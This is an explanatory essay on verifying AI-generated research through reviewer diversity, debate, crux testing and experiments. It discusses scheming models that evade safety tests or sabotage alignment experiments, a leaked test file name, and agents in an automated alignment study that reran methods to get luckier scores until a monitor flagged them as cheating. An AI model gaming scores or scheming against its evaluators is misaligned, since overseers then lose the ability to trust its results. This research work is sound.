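Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a collection of papers. If their misses were independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the errors would escape both. But suppose 10% of all errors are invisible to both reviewers, perhaps because the two models learned the same misconception in training. Each reviewer then misses one in nine of the visible errors, which makes up the rest of its 20%. If those misses are independent, the share that escapes both is

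0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.111.

| Checks | Errors that escape all of them |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% |
| Two similar reviewers | 11.1% |
| Three similar reviewers | 10.1% |
| Ten similar reviewers | 10.0% |
| Two similar reviewers and an independent experiment that misses 30% | 3.3% |

The experiment misses more errors than either reviewer, but it catches 70% of the errors that neither reviewer can detect. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can never reduce the total share of missed errors below 10%.

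Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If two reviewers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example above, ρ is about 0.44. Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 open models from five families (groups of related models, usually from one developer). They read each model's verdict on true and false claims from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for those from different families. Yet pairs from different families accepted almost as many of the same false claims as pairs from the same family (8.9%, compared with 9.8%). With another way of reading the verdicts, they accepted slightly more.

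The formula helps explain why. For two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the errors that both miss from about 10% to about 8%. Keeping both reviewers in the same family but choosing a second one that misses only 15% of errors would do just as well. So an organiser should not accept a weaker reviewer just because it comes from a different developer.

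### Reviewers from different model families

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by fresh copies of the same model found 64 errors (43%). One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%). If the two models had found errors independently, the mixed pair would have found about 64%.

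But the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from a third developer, did no better alone than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also used a program to match comments to errors and did not check the matches by hand.

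*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used a critic from a different model family while searching real software for security flaws. In one software library, the critic found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved, and additional Claude agents had missed these mistakes. But Agarwal did not run the system without the critic for comparison, so the example shows only that such a critic can help.

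Large panels add less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The number of independent judges that would provide the same information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2,

where k is the number of judges. With this correlation, no panel could be worth more than 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for a different task, in which 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

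The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

Combining different reviewers can still catch many more errors, up to a limit. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. If the eleven systems in the reported results had missed errors independently, a given error would have had about a 0.02% chance of escaping all of them, so together they should have caught all 100.

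All seven errors that escaped were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's preregistration details and its statement that it reported every measure. No system flagged the possibility of unreported measures. These seven are real examples of the invisible errors in the calculation, at least for the models Litvak tested.

The drawback of pooling is the number of comments. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates, and Litvak did not check how many were correct. If a single objection were enough to reject a paper, probably no paper would pass.

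#### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Agreement among reviewers doesn't rule out an error they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that detecting such an error from a panel's scores requires an outside reference or an additional assumption.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way around this. An organiser asks each reviewer separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A reviewer that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two reviewers both do this on 6 of 100 pairs, they share an error on at least 6% of the pairs, and the organiser can work this out without knowing any of the answers. But the test cannot detect a shared error when both reviewers accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

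### Testing the point on which a dispute turns

An experiment can provide the outside reference that a panel lacks. Agarwal describes a search by more than 80 AI agents for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One supposed flaw would have let an attacker learn a secret by sending altered messages and observing how the program responded. Ten of the agents were assigned to review this flaw, and all ten confirmed it.

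The agents had all assumed that a message with valid padding (filler at the end of the data) gives the program the real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message with valid padding gives a wrong key, and the program then fails just as it does with invalid padding. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled the library and ran three test cases. The responses that an attacker would have needed to tell apart were identical, so the flaw did not exist.

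Agents can also unanimously reject a real flaw. In another library, they dismissed one because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. An agent told to look for a smaller trigger found a 4.8-kilobyte one, and the flaw later received an official vulnerability number.

Tests need checking too. One of Agarwal's test programs appeared to confirm a leak in a library but had actually detected its own calculation.

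#### Finding the point

Testing every part of a paper is expensive, but a debate can identify the one part worth testing. If the defender and the challenger agree about everything except whether a particular effect still appears when measured with a different instrument, an experiment on that point can settle the dispute.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, developed a method that looks for such a point directly. They call it the crux, meaning a disputed premise, inference or subquestion behind the disagreement. The method works as follows:

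1. Two AI models answer a question separately. If they disagree, each explains its answer.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux.
3. Each reconsiders its answer in light of the crux, and either keeps it or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. The weaker models were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 49.2% after a debate with fixed sides, and 57.0% after reading two separate arguments. With more capable judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

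The comparison with debate makes these results look better than they are. On its own, the stronger model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the models agreed, so it did almost no checking, and most of its errors must have come from cases where both models settled on the wrong answer. The method also assumes that the models try to be honest.

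Disagreement resolution does not include an experiment, but the crux would be a natural thing to test. An organiser could stop the models once they have identified the crux and test it, instead of letting them talk until they agree.

Asking a model in advance which questions a dispute will depend on doesn't work well. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had AI models forecast basketball games and other events many times, then compared pairs of forecasts to find the factual questions on which they disagreed. The models' own predictions of these questions matched them less well than a random shuffle would have. For one game, a model predicted that free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts differed on, among other things, how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game.

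An organiser should therefore look for the crux in real disagreements, ideally across several runs. However, an assumption that every run shares never appears as a crux, even if it is false.

#### How a few checks can mislead a judge

Letting a judge verify a few facts can make a debate less reliable. In a small experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about fictional continents three times. The judge did not have the debaters' descriptions of these places, but could ask another model a limited number of times whether the description supported a particular statement.

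| Questions the judge could ask | Wins for the dishonest debater, larger judge | Wins for the dishonest debater, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

In about 60% of the cases where checking turned the larger judge's right verdict into a wrong one, the judge had asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the model answering its questions called the statement false. In one debate, the judge asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the model should have replied "not addressed". It replied "no", which made the honest debater look wrong. The smaller judge more often confirmed something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, and then trusted that debater on the main question.

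With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. This suggests that the harm came from wrong answers and from checking too little or checking the wrong things, rather than from checking itself. These models are old, and a better system for answering the questions would probably have prevented many of the mistakes. But a scientist who verifies one citation in a paper and then trusts the rest makes the same error as the smaller judge.

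When an experiment replaces these questions, the debaters can reduce both risks by agreeing beforehand on the exact statement to test and what each possible result would mean for the main claim.

### An order of checks for one claim

Suppose an agent reports a new training method for language models that matches the quality of the standard method with 30% less compute. The review cost below is based on Litvak's figure of about $0.30 per paper for GPT-5.5, and the cost of a full rerun is close to the ICML audit's median of $8,900. The other costs are rough guesses.

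| Check | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each reported number to its run | A few cents | Did an experiment produce these numbers? |
| Reviews by models from two developers | About $1 | Does the conclusion follow, and is anything missing? |
| Debate about the most serious objection | A few dollars | What does the dispute turn on? |
| Small experiment on that point | $500 | Which side is right about it? |
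| Full rerun with new random seeds | $9,000 | Does the saving appear again at full size? |
| Tests by other teams on other data | $50,000 or more | Does the saving appear elsewhere? |

The numbers are genuine. One reviewer asks how carefully the agent tuned the standard method. In the debate, the challenger uses the logs to show that the agent tried 40 settings for the new method and only three for the standard one. The defender accepts this but says it makes little difference. The crux is whether the saving would remain if the agent had tuned both methods equally.

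Before anyone tests this, the defender predicts a saving of at least 25% and the challenger predicts at most 10%. They agree that a result in between would mean the paper's claim should be weakened. They also agree that a small model is a fair test, so that neither can object to it after seeing the result. Another agent then tunes both methods equally and finds a saving of 8%. The judge rejects the claim, and nobody pays for the full rerun. If the saving had been 27%, the organiser would have gone on to the full rerun, because a test on a small model can't show whether the saving lasts at full size.

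Doing cheap checks first saves money even if they catch fewer errors. Suppose a $1 review stops 20% of papers and a $9,000 rerun stops 40%. Doing the review first costs an average of 1 + 0.8 × 9,000 = $7,201 per paper, compared with about $9,001 if the rerun comes first. If the checks are independent and any failure ends the process, the cheapest order is by cost divided by the chance of stopping the paper, lowest first.

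This rule does not account for false rejections. A review that raises hundreds of doubtful objections should inform the choice of the next check but not decide the outcome. An objection can decide the outcome if anyone can verify it immediately, such as one pointing out that a table contradicts its log.

The organiser should also test some papers that no reviewer objected to, because those will contain the errors that every reviewer missed. Suppose 10% of these papers contain a serious error, and an experiment detects 70% of such errors. Testing 50 of the papers, chosen at random, then has about a 97% chance of finding at least one error, and the number found gives a rough estimate of how many serious errors the reviewers miss.

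### Claims with no safe direct test

Some claims are too dangerous to test directly. The example most of the literature discusses comes from alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A company may need to know whether its next model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. The most direct test would be to give the model real power and see what it does, but if it is scheming, the result could be catastrophic.

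Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers can therefore study the question only through proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the one that matters. For example, researchers test whether a model answers honestly, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or study weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about a more capable model in real use.

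A proxy can fail for mundane reasons. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being evaluated. The model might behave well for that reason alone. A careful reviewer could confirm every reported score and still overlook the file name.

In most of science, researchers discover such mistakes when they build on a wrong result and something fails, and they then correct it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this process, because developers might release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. Suppose each of ten successive models has a 5% chance of being dangerous and passing its safety assessment anyway. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A drug company with the same error rate could withdraw the harmful drugs,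 but a sufficiently powerful AI system might prevent people from withdrawing it.

#### Safe feedback and direct feedback

Griffin's note *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effects in patients.

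Many tasks have useful intermediate tests. A developer who wants an AI system that makes money can first score it on a virtual trading account, then on a real one, and finally on the value of a whole company. Each step is riskier and more informative than the last, and the developer learns something even from a loss. Research that makes AI more capable has similar feedback, because a good idea eventually raises a score on some test. Griffin claims only that getting this feedback is usually safe, not that the research itself is.

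Alignment research may lack these intermediate steps. A full test would require releasing a misaligned superintelligence, observing the catastrophe and then correcting the model, which is impossible. Rewarding research that looks good to human experts is safe but could produce research that only looks good. Griffin concludes that automated alignment research might fall behind capabilities research even if the alignment problem is solvable.

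The argument depends on two open questions: how much experiments on today's models reveal about models more capable than people, and whether AI improves gradually or in sudden jumps. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, results from one are more likely to apply to the next, and small failures may give a warning before large ones.

#### Using experiments to improve the evaluation

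In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating alignment research, though he names many ways it could fail. He points out that much of this research is ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects more difficulty with conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about the arguments, and where experts already disagree about which existing work is good.

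He proposes automating the empirical part first and using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. Automated researchers could run large numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, on how training carries over to new situations, and on methods for detecting scheming. For example, they could plant errors in thousands of papers and measure which form of debate exposes the most. If a method failed, the researchers would learn from it and nobody would be harmed.

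This partly answers Griffin, because it gives alignment research a large class of safe experiments. It also lowers the target to automated researchers that are as good as the best human experts, so people don't have to evaluate a superintelligence at the start. But a method that works on today's models could fail on much more capable ones, and a scheming model could sabotage the experiments. Carlsmith treats scheming as a separate problem that changes the analysis.

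#### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In a 2026 project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well AI agents do on the measurable part of alignment research (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They chose ten known failures, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model and shared their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the search ran for up to 48 hours.

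A separate program scored every retrained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the new method had closed, as a share of that gap. It then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 50%, 40% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 30%, but the geometric mean would be (0.5 × 0.4 × 0)^(1/3) = 0. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring another.

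The researchers then checked whether the improvements carried over to other tests:

- **A hidden benchmark.** The best-scoring method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, for all ten failures.
- **Larger models.** The improvement remained when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
- **Open-ended audits.** In Petri, a test in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another, the retrained models did better for almost every failure and length of conversation.

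When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This supports using several different proxies, for the same reason that different kinds of reviewer are more useful than copies of the same reviewer.

The agents also outperformed 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which the humans had proposed methods. The comparison was unequal because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is somewhat too high because it was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

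A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a luckier score. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its failure, and the researchers reported none of the flagged methods. The check for lost abilities was weaker, because a model could lose roughly 11 points on a test of general ability and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods.

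In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score in this test, the result is weaker evidence about whether the improvement would carry over to a different test.

Bowkis and colleagues had warned about research that only fallible people can judge, and partly for that reason Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures with good benchmarks. Their success therefore doesn't refute the warning, and they say their results may not extend to such research. They also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. A new model may develop a failure that nobody has built a benchmark for, and the agents would have no score to improve.
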